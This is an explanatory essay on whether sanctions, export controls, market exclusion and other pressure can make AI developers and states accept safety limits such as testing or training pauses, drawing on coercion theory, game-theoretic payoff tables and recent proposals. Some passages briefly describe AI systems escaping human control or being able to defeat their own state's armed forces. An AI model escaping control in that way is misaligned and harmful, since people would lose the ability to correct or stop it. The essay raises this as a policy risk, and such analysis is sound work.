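# Can coercive pressure such as sanctions make powerful actors accept constraints they would reject voluntarily?

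## What coercion is and when a target gives way

Governments, investors and customers sometimes try to force a company or a state to accept a limit it has refused. In AI policy, the limit might be a duty to let outside testers examine a model before its release, or a pause in training. Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, refuses mandatory testing because the delay would help its rivals. A government could threaten to fine it or close a market to it, a pension fund could sell its shares, and a chipmaker could stop deliveries. One government might also press another to restrain the developers based there. Whether the pressure can work depends on whether the target believes that refusing would leave it worse off than giving in.

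Coercion means harming an actor, or threatening to, in order to make it do something it would not otherwise choose. The sender is the party applying the pressure, the target is the party under pressure, and the demand is the act or limit the sender wants. Most of the theory comes from the study of war and diplomacy, particularly the work of the economist Thomas Schelling.

Schelling distinguished two kinds of coercion in "The Art of Commitment," a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep the target from starting something. Compellence, a word he coined, is a threat meant to make the target act or stop what it is already doing. Warning an AI developer not to begin a certain kind of training is deterrence, while making it halt a training run in progress is compellence. Since AI development is well under way, many of the limits at issue in AI safety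 require compellence.

Scholars generally think compellence is harder than deterrence, and Schelling's reasons apply fairly well to companies. A sender that deters can set up its threat and wait, but one that compels has to act first and often has to keep the punishment going until the target complies, so the punishment must be one that the sender can bear too. A government that shuts a popular AI service out of its market immediately takes the service away from its own firms and citizens. The sender also needs a deadline, because without one the target has no reason to act now, but the deadline must leave enough time to comply. The sender must also specify how much compliance is enough. "Do not release this model" is clear, while "cooperate with testing" leaves open which models, which testers and how much access.

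Giving way to a compellent threat is also conspicuous, whereas an actor that holds back under a deterrent threat can claim that it never meant to act, as Biddle (2020) points out in *Coercion Theory*. Sechser, in *Militarized Compellent Threats*, lists other scholars' explanations for why targets resist, including that yielding invites more threats and that compellent threats offend a state's sense of honour. Consistent with these explanations, a review that Biddle cites put the success rate of compellence at about 35 percent.

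Most economic pressure works by withholding something, which eases several of these difficulties. In June 1945 French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, against Allied plans, and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as hostile. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The French depended entirely on those supplies and withdrew. Schelling argued that a cutoff hurts little on the first day and gives the target no single moment at which to fight back.

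### The instruments

A sanction is a restriction on trade, finance, travel or other dealings that a state or group of states (the sender) imposes to change a target's conduct. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) found in *Economic Sanctions* that about 80 percent of sanction regimes in 2023 worked through finance, travel, arms and military dealings rather than restricting trade directly. Secondary sanctions penalise outsiders who do business with the target, so a foreign bank, for instance, has to choose between doing business with the target and with the sender. An export control is a legal limit on selling specified goods or technology, such as advanced chips, abroad.

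Governments can also fine companies for breaking rules or deny them market access, which keeps their products out of a jurisdiction. Procurement exclusion, the measure at issue in the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic, bars a supplier from a government's own contracts and sometimes from those of its contractors. Private actors can divest from a company by selling or refusing to hold its shares or debt because of its conduct. Customers can boycott it by no longer buying its products, and suppliers can refuse to sell to it.

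| Sender | Target | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Companies | Fines, loss of market access, procurement exclusion, export controls, sanctions |
| Investors | Companies | Divestment, refusal of new capital |
| Customers | Companies | Boycott |
| Suppliers | Companies | Refusal to sell chips, computing capacity or data |
| Governments | Governments | Sanctions, secondary sanctions, export controls, loss of market access |

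The largest sanctions database, which Felbermayr and colleagues used, covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 but leaves out unofficial boycotts, including those that Chinese state media have often started against trading partners.

### The condition for giving way

Biddle stresses that the target makes the final decision, however strong the sender is. Five terms are enough to describe that decision. Let S be the loss that the penalty would cause the target, and q the chance that the sender imposes and maintains it. Let V be the target's loss from meeting the demand itself, and R the expected loss from further demands that yielding would invite. Finally, let r be the chance that the sender lifts the penalty, or never applies it, once the target complies.

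A target that refuses expects to lose q × S. A target that yields loses V + R, and it also runs the risk that the penalty falls on it anyway, which adds (1 − r) × q × S. Yielding is therefore cheaper when

q × S > V + R + (1 − r) × q × S

Subtracting the last term from both sides leaves

**r × q × S > V + R**

The left side is a ceiling. A demand that costs the target more than this, counting what may follow from it, will fail.

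In an invented example, a developer stands to lose $10 billion if a government closes its market (S). It thinks the government has an even chance of going through with the closure and sustaining it (q = 0.5), and an 80 percent chance of relenting if the developer complies (r = 0.8). The ceiling on what it will accept is then $4 billion. If the government demands testing that costs $3 billion, and the developer fears no further demands, refusing has an expected cost of $5 billion. Complying has an expected cost of $4 billion, which is the $3 billion for testing plus $1 billion for the risk that the closure happens anyway, so the developer complies. It would refuse a pause in training that costs $20 billion, even if the closure and the later relief were both certain, because the closure would cost it only $10 billion.

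| Invented case | S ($bn) | q | r | Ceiling ($bn) | V + R ($bn) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 | Yields |
| Far larger demand | 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 20.0 | Refuses |
| Target replaces half of what it loses | 5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Refuses |
| Sender more likely to persist | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 3.0 | Yields |
| Target doubts that relief will come | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | Refuses |
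| Target expects $1.5bn of further demands | 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.5 | Refuses |

S depends largely on what substitutes the target can find. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, lists the target's access to other markets, technologies and channels of finance as one of three factors that decide whether sanctions work. When the League of Nations sanctioned Italy for invading Ethiopia in 1935, it left out oil, which mattered most. Pressure is greatest at a chokepoint, a good or service that the target needs and only a few suppliers can provide. S includes only losses that the target can still avoid by complying, so revenue that a company has already lost gives it no reason to yield.

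The loss also does not always reach the people who decide. Biddle notes that leaders under bombardment have often passed the pain on to their populations. Financial penalties can also miss their targets. Iacoviello cites a finding that American sanctions on Russian firms in 2014 tightened credit inside Russia so much that unsanctioned firms shrank more than sanctioned ones.

Sanctions reduce the sender's trade, take effort to enforce, and may provoke retaliation, so the sender may not keep them up. A target that expects to outlast the sender will assign q a low value. The League's members, for example, stopped enforcing their sanctions against Italy altogether.

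Senders tend to neglect r. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) counted threats and assurances (promises that the pressure will end if the target complies) in US national security strategies published since 1987, and found on average thirteen times as many threats. Pauly gives several reasons why a target may doubt an assurance. The sender may have other demands tied to the same penalty, or a second sender may go on punishing after the first is satisfied. Compliance may also reveal information that prompts new threats. A developer that opens its models to outside testers could have all of these worries, since the tests may reveal the faults on which a regulator would base its next demand.

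Pauly also argues that a sender weakens its assurance when it takes steps to make its threat believable. In the invented case, if tougher talk raised q from 0.5 to 0.8 but lowered r from 0.8 to 0.5, the ceiling would still be $4 billion.

A coercer's power can both help and hurt its chances of making a target give way. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro) presented 1,028 Americans with a hypothetical dispute with China, varying China's strength and whether it had shown restraint in the past. When China was stronger, respondents were more inclined to believe its threats but less inclined to believe that it would refrain from new demands. A record of restraint made that promise more credible. Because the respondents were members of the public reacting to a story, the experiment is better evidence of how people reason than of what a cabinet or a board would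 do. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) reaches a compatible conclusion with a formal model, in which a concern for reputation helps explain why threats against much weaker states often fail.

V includes the humiliation of yielding as well as the expense of compliance. According to work that Biddle cites, senders tend to offer too little compensation for that humiliation. For an AI developer, a large part of V may be falling behind competitors, and that part would shrink if they had to follow the same rule.

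Splitting a large demand into smaller ones doesn't get a sender under the ceiling if the target foresees the whole series, because the target will count the later demands in R. For example, a $20 billion demand made in instalments would still cost such a target $20 billion.

Outsiders cannot observe any of these quantities, which are the target's own estimates and may be wrong. The inequality also leaves out partial concessions, which are common. It is mainly useful for identifying why coercion failed. A heavier penalty can make up for doubts about relief, but not if the target sees no chance of relief, because the ceiling is then zero however large S is. Firmer promises of relief do not help if V exceeds anything the sender could inflict.

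### Damage, agreement and changed conduct

Arguments about whether coercion works often depend on how people define success. David Baldwin, a political scientist, suggested that scholars of sanctions may be talking past one another because they ask different questions and use different concepts. People count at least four different results as success.

Economic damage is the easiest effect to show because it appears in trade figures and share prices, but it doesn't show whether the target gave way. Italy suffered severely under sanctions in 1935 and 1936 but continued its invasion of Ethiopia. Felbermayr and colleagues observe that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, almost all scholars agreed that sanctions would do serious economic harm but would not make Russia leave.

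Formal agreement means the target signs something. A developer might sign an agreement to allow outside testing, then give the testers only two days or an older model. Changed conduct means testers get real access and the company acts on what they find. Verifying changed conduct requires inspection, and can take years if the demand is for lasting restraint.

Even when a target complies, the pressure may not be the reason. Pauly calls successful coercion counterfactual because it requires that the target would not have complied without the threat. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons after long foreign pressure, but Pauly attributes the decision to the apartheid government's determination not to leave them to a Black-majority successor. A company that adopts testing during a boycott may have been about to do so anyway to satisfy its insurers or large customers. A case is evidence that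 coercion can make a powerful actor accept what it would otherwise refuse only if the pressure changed the actor's conduct.

### Coercion and denial of means

Pressure can also succeed without changing anyone's mind. The Modern War Institute quotes Schelling's distinction between "taking what you want" and "making someone give it to you". Brute force was his term for taking, which by definition does not need the target's consent. The economic counterpart is to deprive the target of the means to act. A government that keeps advanced chips from a rival may slow the rival's AI development even if the rival agrees to nothing.

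Export controls can serve as coercion or denial, and they are coercion only if compliance would end them. Truman's cutoff in 1945 was coercion because supplies would resume when the French left. Iacoviello reports that few expect the restrictions on China's access to advanced chip-making technology to end in the foreseeable future, whatever China does. If Chinese leaders conclude that nothing they do would end the restrictions, r and the ceiling are both zero. The controls might then impose enormous losses and still give Beijing no reason to accept a limit. They may still be working well as denial, which could be judged by how many chips China obtains and how fast it progresses.

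Depriving a target of means can also persuade it, so the line between the two is not perfectly clean. *Bombing to Win*, Pape's study of air campaigns, defines the value of resisting as the benefit of holding out times the chance of obtaining it, minus the losses from holding out times the chance of suffering them. A sender can therefore reduce the target's chance of success instead of adding to its losses. A developer that concludes it will never get the chips for its next model may agree to a pause because it would then be giving up little.

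Denial alone cannot obtain anything that needs the target's cooperation, a limit Schelling observed in forcible action generally. Cutting off chips may delay a training run, but it cannot make a developer hand over its test results or a government inspect its own laboratories. To get those things, the sender has to offer relief and convince the target that it will follow through, which is harder when the sender also benefits from keeping the target weak.

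## Three views of what pressure can achieve

A target complies when the penalty it can avoid by complying (r × q × S) exceeds what it loses by complying, now and later (V + R). Disagreements about coercing AI developers, or the governments behind them, are mostly about the size of these quantities. Some think a sender can make S overwhelming, because the target cannot get the chips or the customers anywhere else. Sceptics think V and R are so large for a powerful actor that no realistic penalty will exceed them. Others would rather reduce V by getting rivals to accept the same limit together.

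### Pressure works when the target has no substitute

The most detailed plan of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Its researchers believe that anyone who built superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) with present methods would probably cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop every country from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades.

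The United States and China would first form a coalition, without being coerced. Both would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), roughly a quarter of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree, and they expect that to change only if leaders understand the danger.

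The coalition would then bar countries that stay outside from buying AI chips or the machines that make them. In a post defending the plan, MIRI adds restrictions on raw materials and a ban on importing AI services developed in those countries. Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing power, and poor ones would also get technical help. The embargo would therefore work as both coercion and denial.

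If a country kept working towards superintelligence, the coalition would turn to diplomacy and sanctions. The draft lists trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A member that broke the rules could also face sanctions, or have to accept closer monitoring or give up hardware.

Stronger measures come last, though a member could skip the sanctions in an emergency. If there were credible evidence that a state or other actor was trying to build superintelligence, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its facilities. It would have to publish its reasons, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and then stop once the target met those conditions. This commitment to stop would be a written assurance of the kind that Pauly found senders neglect.

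These steps would work better against outsiders than against the founders. The treaty's Executive Council initially has only two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus, so it could not call for sanctions on either without that country's own vote. The other founder would have to act alone. To make leaving hard, the treaty would require a departing state to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters, and the state would remain open to attack if it resumed the race. Scher and colleagues admit that such barriers can fail, since North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. Under their plan, though, the coalition could still destroy clusters that a country refused to give up.

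One objection is that a holdout could build superintelligence while everyone else waits, and that fear of this might keep countries from joining the coalition. MIRI replies that the coalition does not need to include every country, because so few companies can make advanced chips. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of them in a couple of plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that etch the smallest circuits. Three companies dominate the market for specialised memory. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI estimate that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to reproduce this supply chain.

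Meanwhile the holdout's existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. It could not rent computing power from coalition members without their noticing, because inspectors would check what each large cluster was doing. Members would also forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or work on banned research anywhere, making it harder for the holdout to hire the relatively few people with the necessary skills.

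MIRI admits that holdouts would still cause trouble. Their companies could undercut competitors that pay for safety, and their researchers could find ways to train capable models on fewer chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need fewer than 4,000 in three years. MIRI expects much slower progress in a country with few chips, and thinks such a country would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

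The argument also depends on China being a member. China is trying to reproduce each step of the supply chain, and MIRI's claim that non-members would find it virtually impossible to produce the best chips assumes that China, the United States and its close allies are all members. This is a good argument that the two leading powers could coerce almost anyone else, but it does not show that one of them could coerce the other.

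Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose restricting AI companies' access to customers instead of chips. In an October 2026 commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members open their combined markets only to AI companies that meet common safety requirements. The requirements would include mandatory testing before deployment and independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities and set up common systems for reporting incidents.

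The case for acting together is that S grows with each country that joins. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes an unnamed policy adviser at a meeting in Ottawa as saying that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause by himself. A company could do without Canadian customers, but it could not easily replace its customers in India, Japan and the European Union together. Il Foglio's *Le medie potenze possono salvare la governance dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) adds that middle powers can build such a coalition without seeming to want to dominate anyone. A common entry requirement would also bind every competitor selling in those markets, which should lower V for each of them.

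However, a condition on sales would not stop a developer from training a dangerous model and using it internally. The governments would also have to stay united, and Carnegie Endowment's *The Middle Power Moment* (2026) predicts that their differing interests and values will limit their enthusiasm for joint projects. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* goes further and calls the pursuit of leverage by safety advocates in these countries unrealistic.

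### Powerful actors endure pressure

Sceptics generally accept that sanctions can do great economic damage, but doubt that the damage produces concessions when the target cares enough about what the sender wants. Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics who once worked on financial sanctions at the US Treasury, is a moderate sceptic. In *How not to sanction*, he treats high costs to the target as necessary for success but far from sufficient.

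One reason is that the stakes may outweigh the economic pain. R. Harrison Wagner argued in 1988 that a country's dependence on trade does not by itself give its trading partner political influence over it. The target still has to value the trade more than the concession, and it may value its security or territory far more. Robert Pape, writing about sanctions in the 1990s, argued that nationalism made even weak states willing to suffer a great deal before abandoning what they saw as the nation's interests. A government that sees AI as the basis of its future military power would probably see a limit on training as a threat to those interests.

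A target also has to consider future disputes. Drezner argues that a target will concede much less to an enduring rival than to a longstanding ally. Rivals expect to clash again, so a concession now may strengthen the other side later and suggest that more pressure would win more concessions. An ally facing the same demand and penalty has less to fear. States therefore have the most trouble coercing their rivals, the countries they most want to coerce.

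A target fears further demands more when it suspects a hidden one. Drezner thinks the United States hoped its sanctions on Iraq and Iran would help bring down their governments, and that this made a deal nearly impossible, since no government will negotiate its own removal. An AI company might reason the same way about a campaign for outside testing if the campaign's leaders openly wanted the company closed.

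Pressure can also rally support for a country's rulers. Citizens may blame the foreign government for their hardship, and their rulers will encourage them to. Drezner describes how authoritarian governments shift the burden of an embargo onto the poor while their own supporters gain more control over the economy. The longer the sanctions last, the easier it becomes to portray the sender as cruel. Moderates who had argued for dealing with the sender may lose credibility at home, leaving the sender to face people even less willing to compromise.

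Finally, targets adapt and find other partners. After the sanctions that followed its annexation of Crimea in 2014, Russia more than doubled its hard currency reserves, and its elites reduced their exposure to Western finance. China has tried to rely less on the dollar. In the sanctions literature, a "black knight" is a country that makes up for what the sender withholds. Drezner expects Russia and China to become better able to play that role for others as they protect themselves. This is a problem for plans that rely on chokepoints. A chokepoint gives a sender leverage only while the target needs it, and when the sender uses it or even threatens to, the target learns where to invest to reduce that need.

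Drezner accepts that sanctions sometimes work against rivals. He notes that the United States obtained concessions from Libya over its weapons programmes in the early 2000s, and he advises senders to make clear, feasible demands and to show that they will lift the penalty. By that reasoning, a demand for incident reports is more likely to succeed than a demand for a halt. However, some of the limits people most want to impose for AI safety are large ones.

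AI may be an especially hard case because some people believe superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines this belief. Such an advantage would require a leap in capability too fast for other states to match and large enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. A government that holds this belief will expect to be at a rival's mercy if it complies with a training limit and the rival does not, so it will not see the limit as merely a loss of some economic growth.

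Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence. It thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. The American government considers all three outcomes equally bad. Holding back would double the chance of such an outcome, so a government that puts survival first goes ahead.

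A sanction would change that decision only if it outweighed a ten-point rise in the chance of national ruin, and it is hard to think of a trade embargo that would. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake.

The same belief makes the penalty look temporary. Sanctions often take months or years to do the most damage, and a state that expects to win before then can also expect to be strong enough afterwards to end them. MIRI shares this concern, warning that a state which thinks it can reach superintelligence before others stop it may "dash for the finish line." The belief can have these effects even if it is false.

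### Agreement does more than force

Katzke and Futerman think a government with this belief should not want to race at all. They start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, and that states are rational and understand what is at stake. They ask what else follows from these assumptions, without trying to prove them.

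One consequence is a risk of war. If superintelligence would end a rival's ability to defend itself, the rival has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. The racing state can avoid this risk only if the rival does not understand what is happening, if the project stays secret, or if the rival thinks it can win the race itself. The assumption that states are well informed rules out the first, and the data centres are probably too large to hide. If the rival thinks it can win, the race is close and either side could lose.

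Winning would be dangerous too. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its own state's. A decisive advantage requires capabilities to increase very quickly, which is when Katzke and Futerman think the theoretical risk of losing control is highest. A race also leaves less time for safeguards. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over foreigners, so an American project meant to protect democracy might end it.

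If states see these dangers, each would prefer that nobody race. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. They illustrate it with made-up payoffs, where a higher number means a better outcome for the state making the choice:

| Its choice | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
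| Race | 2 | 1 |

Each state does better by matching the other. Holding back yields 10 rather than 2 if the other state holds back, and racing yields 1 rather than 0 if the other state races. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be better whatever the other state did.

Let p be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is greater than one in nine, about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. It only has to make each side moderately confident in the other, and they expect that confidence to grow as both keep to the agreement.

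But this result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be more than 50 percent confident in the other. If it were worth 11, no amount of confidence would be enough, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. The argument therefore depends on governments seeing a solitary victory as a near-disaster. A leader who thinks the dangers are exaggerated, or who would be happy to hold that much power, may value it far more highly.

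Where the argument does hold, it can achieve what sanctions could not. In the example with the 90 percent chance of control, the United States builds superintelligence because it sees a 20 percent chance that China will do so otherwise. If inspections reduced that chance to 5 percent, building would become the riskier choice, and the United States would stop without being threatened.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that a treaty would need little enforcement, because the prospect of war might be enough once leaders understood how dangerous a race would be. They contrast this with Yudkowsky's argument in *TIME* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman's account still relies on fear of force, but that fear comes from the danger of a race, so no coalition has to organise it.

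Katzke and Futerman see political will as the main obstacle, and their argument offers no way to deal with a government that never accepts their diagnosis. The argument also covers only superintelligence. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable and AI will be widely used in both. A country that expects AI to spread gradually, like electricity, has no reason to fear a race in the way they describe. It may still reject testing or audits for ordinary commercial reasons.

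Yudkowsky and Soares do not think a plan can depend on everyone's consent, especially not AI companies'. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, they write that a plan which fails if the heads of OpenAI or Google refuse is "no plan at all." They expect company heads to strongly oppose the right plans. Even a willing executive could do little, because OpenAI and its partner Microsoft might well replace a chief executive who tried to shut OpenAI down, and if it did close, another company would continue the work. They also distrust most of the executives they have dealt with. They therefore want governments to take the decision away from companies and get advice from people who understand chips, data centres and how to monitor foreign compliance.

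This contradicts *The Manhattan Trap* less than it seems to, because Katzke and Futerman are writing about states. Two governments could agree to a halt willingly and then impose it on their companies by law, which is how the MIRI treaty would work in the United States and China. Yudkowsky and Soares hold a fairly similar view of states. They think governments are much less likely to run secret projects if leaders understand that success would kill them, and that the governments most likely to cheat are those that see superintelligence as a strategic asset. Unlike Katzke and Futerman, they would still want a way to stop a government that was not persuaded.

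Others want to use pressure to help bring about an agreement. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded Gladstone AI, expect no treaty between the United States and China under present conditions. In Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they predict that a deadly AI accident could lead the two presidents to negotiate directly, and they want enforcement tools ready for that moment. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, argues that stronger controls on chip exports would improve Washington's negotiating position if it ever sought a treaty with Beijing. That would work only if Washington were willing to relax the controls in return and Beijing believed it would do so.

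### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and seven questions matter most.

1. **Do AI companies reject limits, or only limits that their rivals escape?** If they mainly fear falling behind, a common rule removes much of the cost of complying, and a modest penalty might be enough.
2. **How often do sanctions obtain what the sender demands?** A low success rate would support the sceptics, unless the easiest targets give way at the threat stage and never appear among the sanctions that senders actually impose.
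3. **What distinguishes the states that gave way from those that did not?** MIRI's plan leads one to expect that a lack of substitutes decides the matter. Drezner would look at the size of the demand, the rivalry between the two sides and the promise of relief.
4. **Do divestment, boycotts and shareholder votes change what companies do?** A company can often find other investors and customers, so this kind of pressure should be weak if substitutes matter as much as MIRI thinks.
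5. **Can a government compel an AI company?** Yudkowsky and Soares need the answer to be yes, and so does anyone who hopes to carry out a treaty.
6. **Can other countries compel the United States or China?** The MIRI treaty avoids this problem by starting with both of them as willing members. LaForge and Orr start with neither, though they aim at companies first.
7. **Do limits last when the target accepted them under pressure?** If Katzke and Futerman are right, a limit that each side wants for its own reasons needs little policing. A target that gave in only to escape a penalty has a reason to cheat as soon as the sender stops watching.

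## Whether AI companies reject constraints or only reject being constrained alone

If a developer refuses a constraint because it fears falling behind, a rule that also binds its rivals removes much of its reason to refuse. The same rule does little to persuade a developer that objects to the limit itself. A government therefore needs to know which objection a company has to judge how much pressure it must apply.

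### Two games between developers

Suppose that two developers each choose whether to pause or race. The payoffs below are invented, and higher is again better. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would most like to race while the other pauses:

| Its choice | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 1 |

A developer gets 5 from racing and 3 from pausing if its rival pauses, and 1 from racing and 0 from pausing if its rival races. Each developer therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1, although both would have got 3 by pausing.

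A government could impose a penalty, f, on any developer that races. If the rival pauses, pausing is better when 3 > 5 − f, so f must be above 2. If the rival races, pausing is better when 0 > 1 − f, so f must be above 1. A penalty above 2 therefore makes pausing the best choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty between 1 and 2, each developer does best by doing the opposite of the other, so one may well pause while the other races.

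A developer might instead prefer a joint pause to winning alone, perhaps because it fears losing control of what it builds. The payoffs could then look like this:

| Its choice | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described between states. Let p be the chance that the rival pauses. Pausing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so without a penalty, the developer will pause if p is above one half. If the penalty for racing is above 1, pausing is better even if the rival is certain to race, so the developer doesn't need to trust the rival.

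The thresholds of 2 and 1 come from made-up payoffs, so the gap between them means little. The effect of p, the developer's confidence that its rival will pause, is more interesting. In the prisoner's dilemma, the penalty has to exceed 1 + p, which rises with confidence because racing alone has the highest payoff. In the trust dilemma, the penalty has to exceed 1 − 2p, which falls to zero when p reaches one half.

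| Chance that the rival pauses | Penalty needed in the prisoner's dilemma | Penalty needed in the trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | above 1 | above 1 |
| 25% | above 1.25 | above 0.5 |
| 50% | above 1.5 | almost none |
| 100% | above 2 | none |

In a trust dilemma, inspections that show each company what the other is doing can replace part of the penalty, but in a prisoner's dilemma, inspections mainly help a government catch and punish a company that races.

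The outcome also depends on how many companies the government can bind. If it can bind only one of two, and the unbound company knows its rival must pause, then in a trust dilemma the unbound company will pause too, because it gets a payoff of 4 from pausing and 3 from racing. In a prisoner's dilemma it will race, for a payoff of 5.

The penalty f is the expected loss that the developer could avoid by pausing, which is r × q × S in the earlier inequality. If the government has only an even chance of imposing a fine, the fine has to be twice f.

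In both games, a developer would sincerely support an enforced rule for everyone, because it prefers a joint pause to a joint race. Support for such a rule therefore can't show which game the companies are playing. It can only distinguish them from a company that rejects the constraint itself and prefers a joint race, for example because it thinks the dangers are exaggerated.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for

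In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly rejected an open letter calling for a pause, arguing that it left out technical nuances. Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026) reports that by September 2026 he was telling staff that OpenAI might slow down, possibly with other laboratories, though he accepted that some companies might refuse.

Many of the people who build the models had already taken a similar position. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier," asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison, who counted 1,324 soon afterwards, names Anthropic's chief executive,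 Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signatories were asking for the ability to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown at the time.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises the developers' reasoning as the claim that no company or country can slow things down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this problem a prisoner's dilemma, which assumes that each laboratory would keep racing even after the others had stopped. The difficulty of stopping alone doesn't establish that, because companies in a trust dilemma face it too.

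On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, since the other steps need others' cooperation. In *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, Singh (2026) reported that Altman replied that he agreed and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right."

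The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei arguing that companies should set standards voluntarily until there is legislation, and that this would go better if permanent evaluators could verify what each company was doing. His plan aims to raise p, which makes sense in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would also need a penalty.

Anthropic had already made one of its promises depend on its rivals. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it plans to use as its models become more capable. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that is far ahead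 can pause for a while and stay ahead, so the clause limits pausing to times when it would do Anthropic little competitive harm. This is good evidence that Anthropic thought pausing alone would hurt it too much to promise in advance.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed five principles for federal law. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model, submit to tests that could block its release, and admit evaluators. They could train more capable systems only if they met matching safety standards. Gupta explains in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* that they would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor.

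Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, which the mathematician Olle Häggström finds hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extreme capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days to that process, while six waits under the proposed law would add between 360 and 540 days. Häggström may be right about the danger, but the two figures also show unusually directly how much Anthropic's willingness to wait depends on its rivals. Anthropic says it would accept a delay four to six times as long if they had to accept it too.

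OpenAI answered within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities and said that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. OpenAI wanted shared standards so that more cautious companies would not be at a disadvantage, and complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. A developer with a low p would say this in a trust dilemma, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to say it.

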